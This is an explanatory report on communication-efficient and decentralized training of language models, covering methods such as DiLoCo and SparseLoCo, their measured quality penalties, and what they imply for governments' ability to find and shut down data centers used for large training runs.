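# Low-bandwidth and decentralized AI training, and what it does to the power to cut off data centers

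## Why large training runs have depended on a few sites

Low-bandwidth training means training one AI model on computers that exchange little data. In decentralized training, many independent parties use such methods to build a model together, usually over the ordinary internet. Companies have instead trained most of the largest models by putting tens of thousands of specialized chips in one place, with very fast links between them and a very large power supply.

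Because large training runs have depended on a few sites, a government or grid operator could stop a run by acting on only a few buildings. A data-center chokepoint is a facility, or a supply to it, whose loss would stop a training run. How hard a chokepoint is to avoid depends on why the chips had to be close together.

### One step of training

A language model is a long chain of calculations that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for good values for them. In each step, the machines run a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or word fragment), and they compute the loss, a single number that measures how far off the predictions were. They then work backward through the calculations to find how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The resulting list is the gradient. The machines shift every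 parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins from the new values.

One chip would take too long to process enough text this way. The standard solution is data parallelism, in which several full copies of the model, called replicas, process different parts of the batch at once. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the procedure. All replicas start with identical parameters, and each computes a gradient from an equal share of the batch. The machines combine these gradients into one and send it back to every replica, and all replicas apply the same update.

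After each step, the replicas have exactly the parameters that one enormous machine would have reached. Suppose a batch holds four examples, which give gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for some parameter. A single machine averages them and gets 5. If one replica takes the first two examples and another takes the rest, their averages are 3 and 7, which again average to 5. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks the same equality in code.

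The equality holds only while the replicas are identical. A gradient describes how to improve the parameters it was computed from, so an average of gradients from two different sets of parameters is not the right correction for either. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) states formally that parallel training matches training on one device if every example counts exactly once, all devices hold the same values (up to rounding) whenever they use or exchange them, and every device finishes a step before any device starts the next. Otherwise, the parameters drift from the single-device result.

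That theorem concerns equivalence to single-machine training, and a run that departs from the single-machine path may still produce a good model. DiLoCo, a method that lets replicas train separately for up to hundreds of steps before combining their results, relies on this. But according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), naive attempts to synchronize less often severely degrade training, because the replicas diverge and their gradients go stale. Conventional runs therefore synchronize after every step.

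### What the exchange costs

The gradient contains one number per parameter, so its size is the number of parameters times the bits in each number (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026). For a large model, that is a lot of data to move at every step.

*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At 32 bits per parameter, one gradient is about 21.5 trillion bits. The machine has to send and receive that much for each update, 43 trillion bits in all, which takes a little over 8 days at that speed. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, so the run needed about 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, they would take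 about 5,000 years.

Data centers have far wider links. Each server in a current Nvidia rack has several network ports that carry 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the total for a rack of 72 chips at 28.8 terabits per second. The same sum then comes out very differently:

| Link | One update | 235,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
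| Home upload, 60 Mbps | 8 days | about 5,000 years |
| One data-center port, 400 Gbps | 107 seconds | about 290 days |
| All ports of one 72-chip rack, 28.8 terabits per second | 1.5 seconds | about 4 days |

These figures cover communication alone and assume no compression and no overlap between sending and computing, but the middle row still shows that conventional training at this size needs many fast links in parallel. Epoch AI calculates that a 60 Mbps connection could synchronize a model of at most about 600 million parameters in ten minutes, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size.

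How much a slow exchange delays training depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, the chips compute for 4 seconds per step and synchronize for 1, so they spend a fifth of the time communicating. If synchronization took 60 seconds, as over the public internet, they would do useful work only 6.25% of the time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly estimates that a 60-second transfer would make training roughly ten times longer for Meta's Llama, where a step took about 6.2 seconds. The paper considers this case because a treaty might deliberately restrict the links between chips to make forbidden runs too slow to be worth attempting.

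Network capacity limits training across distant sites more than distance itself does. A signal in optical fiber travels 1,000 kilometers in about 5 milliseconds, but capacity is plentiful inside a building and scarce between cities unless somebody pays for dedicated fiber.

Memory limits are another reason to keep the machines together. In plain data parallelism, every device stores the parameters, the gradients and the optimizer state (running records that the update rule keeps for each parameter), according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). At 32 bits each, 671 billion parameters take up about 2.7 terabytes, and their gradients take up the same again. No single chip can hold that much, so developers spread each copy of the model over many chips, either by dividing its layers among them (pipeline parallelism) or by dividing the calculations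 within a layer (tensor parallelism). The chips must then pass intermediate results to one another in the middle of a step, before there is any gradient to exchange, so each copy needs its own cluster of chips connected by fast links.

### Power in one place

Putting many chips at one site concentrates their demand for power there. As of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing hardware at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), compared with about 946 MW at SpaceX's Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI infers its site figures from cooling equipment, chip counts, permits and satellite images, and estimates that about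 four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures exclude power for cooling, which adds to the load on the grid.

The largest sites are also growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The 86 sites in its database held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026. Operators divide their sites among many jobs and customers, so a gigawatt site does not necessarily host a gigawatt training run.

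Power on this scale is hard to get in one location. In the United States, requests to connect a load of 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI, and utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for a customer who might go bankrupt. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) cites power and permitting as strong reasons why training is outgrowing individual data centers. Developers have reason to keep chips in one place because the chips must communicate, but past a certain size, grid limits lead them to look for a second site.

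### Why concentrated computing is governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects with four properties that make them easier to control: outsiders can detect large collections of them, their holders can deny others the use of them, anyone can count them, and very few companies produce them. Cutting off a data center depends mainly on being able to detect its chips and deny their use.

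The argument that large AI clusters can be detected is that each needs tens of thousands of chips, a building the size of several football fields, heavy cooling and a complicated permit for power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers of more than 100 MW existed in 2023. Their example of an AI supercomputer, with 20,000 chips, drew about 25 MW. New Carlisle's capacity is some forty times that, so the argument has become stronger since 2024 for the very largest sites. Epoch AI's database is also evidence that such sites can be detected, since outsiders compiled it from public material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on future AI agreements.

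The images show only a building. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner might put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that even knowing where a data center is does not reveal what its chips are computing. A regulator needs reports from the owner to find that out. Without them, it could cut off a whole facility, including any hospital records or web shops hosted there, but could not cut off just one training run.

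Whoever possesses a chip decides who may use it and, at the extreme, can deny access by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. A government that wants to deny access must be able to give orders to the owner or to the utility that supplies the site. That is much easier with a few large domestic facilities than with thousands of small ones in many countries.

Sastry and colleagues wrote that control through hardware works better when a capable model takes a great deal of computing, when computing is expensive, and when a large amount of it requires a large data center. They expected progress in communication-efficient training to erode the last condition, though they added that a decentralized run would probably still consume enormous resources. They also suggested chips that communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of approved partners, so that nobody could assemble a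 large cluster without permission. The same progress could weaken this measure, because a cap on bandwidth restrains only the runs that need more than it allows.

### What ties a run to a facility

Large training runs have depended on a few sites because they needed fast links, memory, power in one place, uninterrupted operation and central coordination. Cutting off a facility will stop a run that still depends on it for any one of these. A cutoff can also partly succeed by slowing the run, since a run at a tenth of its former speed may be too slow to be useful.

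Developers can train a model across separate sites without fast links if the replicas synchronize so rarely, or send so little data, that ordinary connections can carry the traffic without leaving chips idle. The model must also be nearly as good as one trained over fast links with the same amount of computing. If making up for limited communication takes several times as many chips, the developer needs less bandwidth but much more power.

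A site that must be able to continue training alone needs enough memory for a full replica of the model, plus its gradients and optimizer state. A replica can instead be split across sites, but then the machines must be able to pass intermediate results over slow links, and each part needs a spare copy, because a model missing a block of its layers cannot compute anything useful.

To finish a training run after some sites are cut off, a developer needs enough chips at the remaining sites and electricity there that the same authority cannot switch off. Ten buildings supplied by one substation can all be cut off at once. A developer would need more than a hundred 10 MW sites to match New Carlisle's capacity.

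Conventional training also depends on every machine working. Each step waits for all the gradients, so one missing replica holds up the rest. Kryś and colleagues describe ordinary data parallelism as fragile when machines fail. A run could outlast a cutoff only if the surviving replicas continued without the lost one and a recent copy of the parameters existed elsewhere.

Central coordination is the least physical of the ties. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralization, in which the replicas synchronize through a single server, from operational centralization, in which an organization assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages the resources. Seizing the server or ordering the organization to stop could end a run even if all its chips still had power. To remove this vulnerability, the machines would have to find one another, check one another's work and admit new machines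 without anyone in charge. Peer-to-peer networks like this exist in other fields, such as blockchains, but as of 2025 no training system had become fully decentralized.

### One company's sites or many parties' machines

Developers can spread a training run over many places in two different ways, which Kryś and colleagues say policy debates confuse. In the first, a single organization trains one model across several distant data centers and coordinates the whole process. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training but also accept "multi-data-center training", which is clearer because every large run is now distributed over many chips, even inside one building. In the second, decentralized training, a community supplies the computing and no central entity coordinates it.

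They sort training runs by the number of parties and the number of locations. xAI trained Grok 3 alone in one location, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 alone across several. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, had many contributors in many locations. They know of no case in which many parties had their chips in one location. Epoch AI uses "decentralized training" more loosely, applying it even to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run by one developer over dedicated fiber.

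Both kinds of training can use the same low-communication methods, but they reduce different dependencies. A company that trains across several data centers is not limited by the power supply at any one site, and a cutoff at one site need not end its run. Its sites are still large, however, and Epoch AI considers computing easy to track whether it is in a few massive data centers or in many smaller but still large ones on a dedicated fiber network. An authority that can no longer end the run by closing one building can still send an order to the company.

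Decentralized training also weakens that option, though by less than the definition suggests. Read strictly, "no central entity" would exclude every run so far, including INTELLECT-1, since Kryś and colleagues say that no system has yet met that standard. The existing runs differ from other training runs in who owns the machines. Prime Intellect did not own all the computers that trained INTELLECT-1, but it organized the run, so a government that could not reach the contributors might still have reached the company.

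## Synchronizing less often: DiLoCo

DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") lets the replicas train separately for tens or hundreds of steps, then combines the overall changes in their weights. It uses these instead of gradients because gradients from replicas with different weights would no longer be compatible. The sites need to communicate only occasionally, which removes much of the reason for putting all the chips in one building.

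### From local SGD to DiLoCo

The simplest training rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every parameter against its gradient by a distance that depends on a constant called the learning rate. In local SGD, several machines run SGD separately for some steps and then average their parameters. Researchers have invented the method several times since the early 1990s, as Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) recount in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as federated averaging, a way to train models on phones without collecting their owners' data. Sebastian Stich studied it in 2018 as a way to reduce communication between machines.

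Earlier studies gave reason to doubt that local SGD would work for large models. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues found that image classifiers got worse with 16 or more replicas, and concluded that local SGD has trouble at scale. Most studies also had the machines synchronize at least once every 20 steps, which is too often for a slow link.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) has each replica take 500 steps between synchronizations. Within each replica, it replaces SGD with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. It also replaces the plain average with a momentum update.

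### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Call the shared parameters θ, the number of replicas M and the number of inner steps H.

1. Every replica copies θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps with AdamW on its own share of the data. AdamW keeps running records of each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to give each parameter its own step length.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference is its pseudo-gradient: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
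4. The system averages the pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An outer optimizer updates the shared parameters with Nesterov momentum. It keeps a running total v of past averages, in which older ones fade: v ← μv + Δ. It then moves the parameters: θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv).
6. Every replica receives the new θ, and the next round begins.

Here η is the outer learning rate and μ sets how slowly the influence of old rounds fades. Douillard and colleagues set η to 0.7 and μ to 0.9. The replicas don't share their AdamW records, because sharing them tripled the traffic without significantly improving the model.

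In the 2023 experiments, a separate server carried out the outer update for machines that were not all in the same region, so losing that server would have stopped the exchange. But the method does not require a separate server. In Charles and colleagues' version, the replicas compute the average among themselves.

### Why momentum beats plain averaging

With η = 1 and μ = 0, step 5 averages the replicas' parameters, as federated averaging does. Suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00 and two replicas bring it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging moves the parameter to 0.92 and carries nothing over to the next round. With momentum, if every round produced the same average, the steps would grow to η/(1 − μ) = 7 times that average, or 0.56. If the average instead alternated between 0.08 and −0.08, the steps would stay at about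 0.08. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in directions that persist from round to round, without amplifying movement back and forth.

Averaging also shortens the update. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that the replicas' pseudo-gradients are almost perpendicular to one another, so the average of eight is only about a third as long as any one of them. Momentum restores some of the lost length.

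This explanation is informal. A pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, as Charles and colleagues note, so the case for treating it like one rests on experiments. In experiments by Douillard and colleagues, plain averaging and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, both did poorly as the outer update.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, measured the difference on a model of 178 million parameters. Conventional training reached a loss of 2.881. With eight replicas, DiLoCo reached 2.950 with momentum and 2.990 without it. With 128 replicas, it reached 3.355 with momentum and 3.601 without it. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise found DiLoCo consistently better than local SGD when the model saw the same data several times.

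### How much waiting it saves

A model of 10 billion parameters, at 32 bits each, has a pseudo-gradient of 320 billion bits. Sending it over a 1 Gbps link takes 320 seconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the machines exchange after every step, they compute for 20 seconds and wait for 320, so they are idle 94% of the time. If they exchange after 500 steps, they compute for 10,000 seconds between exchanges and are idle about 3% of the time.

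Many experiments use intermediate settings. On the same link, exchanging every 100 steps would leave the machines idle 14% of the time, and exchanging every 30 would leave them idle 35%.

Charles and colleagues simulated the same trade-off for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 20-second steps. To keep the chips busy half the time, conventional training needed about 324 Gbps between sites. DiLoCo needed 4.3 Gbps with 100 inner steps and 1.7 Gbps with 300. A company can rent a connection that fast between cities, but home connections are far slower. Compressing the pseudo-gradients and sending them in the background can reduce the required bandwidth further.

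### The first experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They measured perplexity, the loss on an exponential scale. A perplexity of 15 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. In the main experiment, they trained a 150-million-parameter model conventionally for 24,000 steps, then continued for 64,000 steps with eight replicas that synchronized every 500 steps.

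| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Computing | Time, ignoring communication | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Conventional, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat conventional training that used the same amount of computing and number of steps, while communicating 500 times less. But increasing the batch size eightfold is an inefficient way to use eight times the computing. A single replica that used the same computing to train for more steps did better than either, though it took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up some compute and data efficiency to finish sooner.

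The result held under several changes. Starting DiLoCo from random parameters, with no conventional training first, raised perplexity by only 0.1 points. Giving each replica text on different topics made little difference to the final model. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

Adding replicas helped less and less. Each replica used its own data and computing, so the run with 64 replicas used eight times as much of both as the run with 8, but this lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

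Two of the tests help show what happens when sites drop out. In one, each replica had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, and when it missed one, it kept training from its own parameters. This raised perplexity by 2.1%. In the other, the number of replicas changed during training. A run that fell from eight replicas to four halfway through ended about as well as one that grew from four to eight, so the total amount of computing mattered more than when it was available. A run that loses half its sites can therefore keep its progress, but it needs more time or new machines to complete the planned computing.

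### How the penalty depends on size and number of replicas

In the 2023 tests, total computing grew with the number of replicas. A developer deciding whether to spread out a run needs to know what happens when the total stays fixed. Charles and colleagues measured this for seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight replicas. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the replicas split each batch and synchronized every 30 steps. They tuned the settings separately for each case and used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

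The table gives the change in loss compared with conventional training, for a selection of sizes. Lower is better.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

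The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model grows. With two replicas, it disappears at a few billion parameters. With four, it stayed at about 0.3% from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, so these results do not establish that it keeps falling. The two largest models may have performed worse because nobody had tuned the settings for them.

Charles and colleagues also ran DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication. It beat conventional training at every size, by 0.4% at 2.4 billion parameters, because the outer momentum improves training by itself. A developer with all its chips in one building could do the same, so the penalty for splitting a 2.4-billion-parameter run into eight is about 1.5%, not the 1.1% measured against conventional training.

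Making up for a small increase in loss can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI interprets these results as showing that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their runs gives a similar answer. In their formula, loss is proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M is the number of replicas. Using eight replicas instead of one therefore multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, an increase of 2.4%. Offsetting that increase takes a model about 28% larger and, since the training data grows with the model, about 1.6 times the compute.

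The same conversion gives a factor of about 2.2 at 35 million parameters and 1.35 at 2.4 billion. These factors may be too low, because the formula lets loss fall toward zero as models grow. Real loss probably levels off above zero, so each further improvement takes more compute. Charles and colleagues got better predictions from formulas that allowed for this.

Even a factor of 1.5 would probably not deter a developer that had chips at several sites but could not get enough power at a single site. But the developer would need 50% more computing and the electricity to run it.

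Taking more inner steps between exchanges also raises the loss, but by less. In Horoi and colleagues' tests with eight replicas, loss rose from 2.950 with 30 inner steps to 2.976 with 120 and 3.008 with 240. Charles and colleagues found that infrequent exchanges degrade larger models less. But the penalties they measured were for 30 inner steps, and the often-quoted 500-fold saving in communication comes from much smaller models tested in 2023.

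### Why many replicas cost more

With dozens of replicas, the penalty becomes severe in small models. Horoi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model across 64 replicas and reached a loss of 2.863. Their conventionally trained 178-million-parameter model reached 2.881 with about an eighth of the computing, so splitting the run cancelled almost all the benefit of the larger model. For a 134-million-parameter model, *LACCO* (2026) found that DiLoCo's loss rose by about 7% as the number of replicas increased from 2 to 16.

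Drift between the replicas from one exchange to the next seems to explain only a small part of the extra loss. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 64 replicas average their parameters after every step, which leaves no time to drift. With AdamW, the loss of a 178-million-parameter model was 9.6% above that of conventional training, compared with 11.4% when the replicas ran DiLoCo with 30 inner steps.

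Most of the damage must therefore come from elsewhere, and Belilovsky and colleagues trace it to the way AdamW rescales gradients. Conventional training averages the gradients and then rescales the result, whereas DiLoCo's replicas each rescale their own gradients before averaging. An extreme form of rescaling would keep only a gradient's sign. If two replicas had gradients of 9 and −1, conventional training would average them to 4 and rescale that to 1, a full step, while separate replicas would rescale them to 1 and −1, which cancel out. The problem worsens as a batch of fixed size is split among more replicas, because each replica's gradient is based on fewer examples and is therefore noisier.

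More frequent exchanges would not fix this problem, but a different training rule can reduce it. With 96 replicas and a 512-million-parameter model, Belilovsky and colleagues found a penalty of 12% for AdamW and only 2.1% for SPlus, each measured against conventional training with the same rule. SPlus was not the best rule for conventional training, however, and its 96-replica run was 3.9% worse than the best conventional result.

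Horoi and colleagues changed the averaging instead, so that a few strong directions could not dominate the combined update. With 128 replicas and a 178-million-parameter model, this cut the penalty from 16.5% to 9.7%. The Google DeepMind team tried the same kind of averaging in its own system, where it did worse than simpler methods, so the gain may depend on the set-up.

Larger models may tolerate more replicas because they train on larger batches, which give each replica more tokens. The 512-million-parameter runs used batches of about 2 million tokens, or roughly 30,000 for each of 64 replicas. DeepSeek-V3's batches of 63 million tokens would give each of 64 replicas almost a million. The experiments so far do not test whether that is enough to remove the penalty.

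### The nanochat dispute

After the main training phase, developers train a model further to follow instructions and answer questions. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) reported that a DiLoCo model can respond worse to this later training than a conventionally trained one, even when their losses nearly match. They trained a model of about 550 million parameters using nanochat, a small open-source program by Andrej Karpathy that covers every stage of building a chatbot. Eight replicas synchronized every 100 steps in the main training phase and every 30 in the later ones.

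The DiLoCo model was already worse after the main phase, scoring 0.179 on a combined benchmark against 0.207 for conventional training. After the later phases, it got 24.7% on MMLU, a test of four-choice exam questions, which is no better than guessing. The conventional model got 33.0%. The DiLoCo model did no better when its later phases used conventional training, scoring 24.5%. Acker and colleagues concluded that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way later training could not repair.

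Their run was unusually poor from the start, however, with a loss gap of 0.15 to 0.20. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of 0.045 for a model of the same size with the same number of replicas. Exchanging every 100 steps instead of every 30 probably explains little of the difference, because an even larger change added only 0.026 in Horoi and colleagues' tests. Acker and colleagues took their settings from the scaling-law study, whose replicas used only AdamW, but nanochat also uses Muon, another update rule. Poor tuning is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the collapse.

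DiLoCo's developers replied in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens three ways: conventionally, with eight replicas under a newer version of DiLoCo, and with the same eight replicas under simulated hardware failures. They then gave all three models identical further training.

| Test | Conventional | DiLoCo | DiLoCo with failures |
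|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU (many languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

The results do not resemble a collapse, but the team argues that the nanochat model had fallen behind in the main training phase and that later training does not close such gaps, so DiLoCo has to match conventional training from the beginning.

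This shows that the damage is avoidable, at least in a larger model with careful tuning. The nanochat result may still be correct, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect. The newer system sends part of the model at every step and covers all of it every 24 steps, so its replicas have less time to diverge. Its advantage in mathematics is probably partly noise, since the two DiLoCo runs scored almost seven points apart, but both runs lost about three points on the knowledge test.

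### The largest scale measured

To measure DiLoCo's penalty, somebody must also train the same model conventionally. This doubles the expense, so the comparisons have only been made on models much smaller than the leading ones.

The largest model for which any of these studies compared loss had 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues trained it with at most four replicas, and their largest model with eight replicas had 2.4 billion parameters. The Google DeepMind team compared benchmark scores and found no drop in quality with eight replicas in models of up to 9 billion parameters, but a slight drop with 16 replicas in a 2-billion-parameter model. The team's 5-billion-parameter model was trained on far more text and used the most computing of any of these comparisons, about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. INTELLECT-1 took about twice that.

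*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the limit slightly higher, saying that the experiments behind its estimates reached at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The papers by Horoi, Belilovsky and their colleagues, which appeared later that year, used up to 128 replicas, but only for models with 178 million parameters. Their largest model had about a billion parameters.

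The evidence is therefore strongest for a company splitting a run among two to eight sites, but even that evidence comes from models with less than a sixtieth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that extrapolating from such experiments could overestimate or underestimate the capability of large dispersed runs.

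## Sending less data and hiding the wait

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one still carries a number for every parameter, so larger models need longer exchanges. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three sites training a 100-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbps links. At 32 bits per number, an exchange moves about 533 gigabytes and takes 71 minutes. If the replicas take 500 one-second inner steps between exchanges, they compute for about 8 minutes before each wait.

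A developer can shorten the wait by sending less data, or hide it by letting the replicas train while the data travels. In this example, hiding the wait is not enough, because 8 minutes of computing can cover only 8 of the 71 minutes.

### Fewer bits per number

Quantization rounds each number to one of a few allowed values, so the sender only has to transmit which value it chose. Four bits can distinguish sixteen values. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) uses a 4-bit format with one bit for the sign and three for a power of two. This is very coarse, but only the messages use it. The replicas still train and add up the messages they receive at 32 bits. They found no loss of quality, even in models with a billion parameters.

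Lossless compression, which restores every number exactly, saves far less, so methods for slow links discard some information. *ZipCCL* (2026), for example, used lossless compression and sped up communication by at most 1.35 times on a cluster of 64 chips.

Rounding errors can build up when replicas add their numbers together. In the usual procedure, each replica adds its own numbers to a partial sum, rounds the result and passes it to the next. In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead had each replica add up the numbers for one part of the model, which it received directly from all the others, so each number is rounded only twice.

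### Sending only the largest changes

In top-k sparsification, a replica sends only the k largest values in its pseudo-gradient, along with their positions, and the receivers treat the rest as zero. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) found that a 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.70 when replicas sent the largest 3% of values, compared with 2.98 when they sent a random 3%.

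Top-k alone would never send the update for a parameter that needs a small change in the same direction every round. Error feedback corrects this by keeping the unsent remainder and adding it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. Suppose a parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.01 in every round, only values above 0.05 are sent, and the remainder shrinks by 5% per round. The replica sends the total in the sixth round, when it passes 0.05.

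Sarfi and colleagues combined top-k, quantization and error feedback in a method called SparseLoCo. Each replica m starts a round with the shared parameters θ and a remainder eₘ, which is zero at first. After H inner steps, it has parameters θₘ, and the exchange proceeds as follows:

1. The replica computes its pseudo-gradient: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
2. It adds the old remainder, slightly reduced: aₘ = βeₘ + Δₘ.
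3. It selects the largest values and rounds them: sₘ = Q(Top-k(aₘ)).
4. It sends sₘ and keeps the rest: eₘ ← aₘ − sₘ.
5. Every replica averages the messages and updates the shared parameters: θ ← θ − η(s₁ + … + s_M) / M.

Q stands for quantization, η is the outer learning rate, and β, usually 0.95, sets how slowly the remainder fades. The remainder includes the rounding errors from step 3, so later rounds can correct those too. With this correction, 2 bits per value gave the same loss as 32 bits. With 1 bit, the loss rose from 2.70 to 4.79.

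Step 5 has no outer momentum, although momentum improves DiLoCo. When Sarfi and colleagues added top-k to standard DiLoCo, the model became much worse at high compression, with or without error feedback. They suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large values it receives until they dominate the updates. The same problem may explain why Douillard and colleagues, who kept the momentum, found top-k significantly worse than 4-bit rounding.

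SparseLoCo can do without momentum because the remainder, like momentum, is a fading sum of past pseudo-gradients. To check that the remainder could replace momentum, Sarfi and colleagues gave each DiLoCo replica its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its entries after every round, much as top-k removes the largest values from the remainder. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without momentum.

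### How small the messages get

The largest model trained with SparseLoCo is Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained by replicas that communicated over the internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and had each replica send the 64 largest from every block. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to identify its position among the 4,096. A block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or about 0.22 bits per parameter, which is 146 times less than 32 bits.

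The message for the whole model shrinks from 2.3 trillion bits to 16 billion. At 100 Mbps, a replica can upload it in under 3 minutes instead of about 6.5 hours.

Most of the remaining data consists of positions. In theory, each position could be encoded in 7.4 bits, which would make the messages a third smaller. Lidin and colleagues found that encoding this compact took too long to compute, but Sarfi and colleagues came close to the limit in their own tests with negligible delay.

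Downloading takes longer than uploading. Replicas select different positions, so a message would keep growing if others were added to it along the way. Instead, each replica downloads all the others' messages and adds them up. Thérien and colleagues point out that this traffic grows in proportion to the number of replicas. With 20 replicas, each must download 19 messages, or about 300 billion bits, which takes 10 minutes at 500 Mbps.

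Lidin and colleagues report a much shorter average of 70 seconds per exchange, at no more than 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. This is hard to reconcile with the size of their messages, which should take about 145 seconds just to upload.

If the replicas send every value and pass on partial sums, each receives about twice as much data as one message contains, however many replicas there are. At 4 bits per value, that is about 8 bits per parameter. SparseLoCo's downloads would exceed this at around 37 replicas. Its uploads would still be far smaller, which matters on connections that upload much more slowly than they download.

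### Fewer values or fewer exchanges

Sending fewer values and exchanging less often both reduce traffic, but each does more harm when combined with the other. Sarfi and colleagues measured this on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Conventional training reached a loss of 2.69.

| Inner steps | DiLoCo, all values | SparseLoCo, 1.56% of values | SparseLoCo, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
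| 15 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.70 (3.12% of values) |
| 50 | 2.81 | 2.89 | 2.78 (12.5%) |
| 100 | 2.87 | 3.02 | 2.82 (25%) |

Covenant-72B's replicas sent 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.56%. At that level, SparseLoCo performs better than DiLoCo when both use 15 inner steps, but worse when both use 50. Covenant-72B used 30, so it is unclear from these tests whether compression reduced the model's quality.

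More inner steps probably spread the change over more parameters, so a replica has to send more values to describe it. In the best settings, the share of values sent rises slightly faster than the number of inner steps, so exchanging less often does not reduce the number of values sent over the whole run. Small, frequent messages gave a better model than large, rare ones for about the same total traffic. The loss was 2.79 when replicas sent 0.78% of values every 15 inner steps, and 2.94 when they sent 6.25% every 100 steps.

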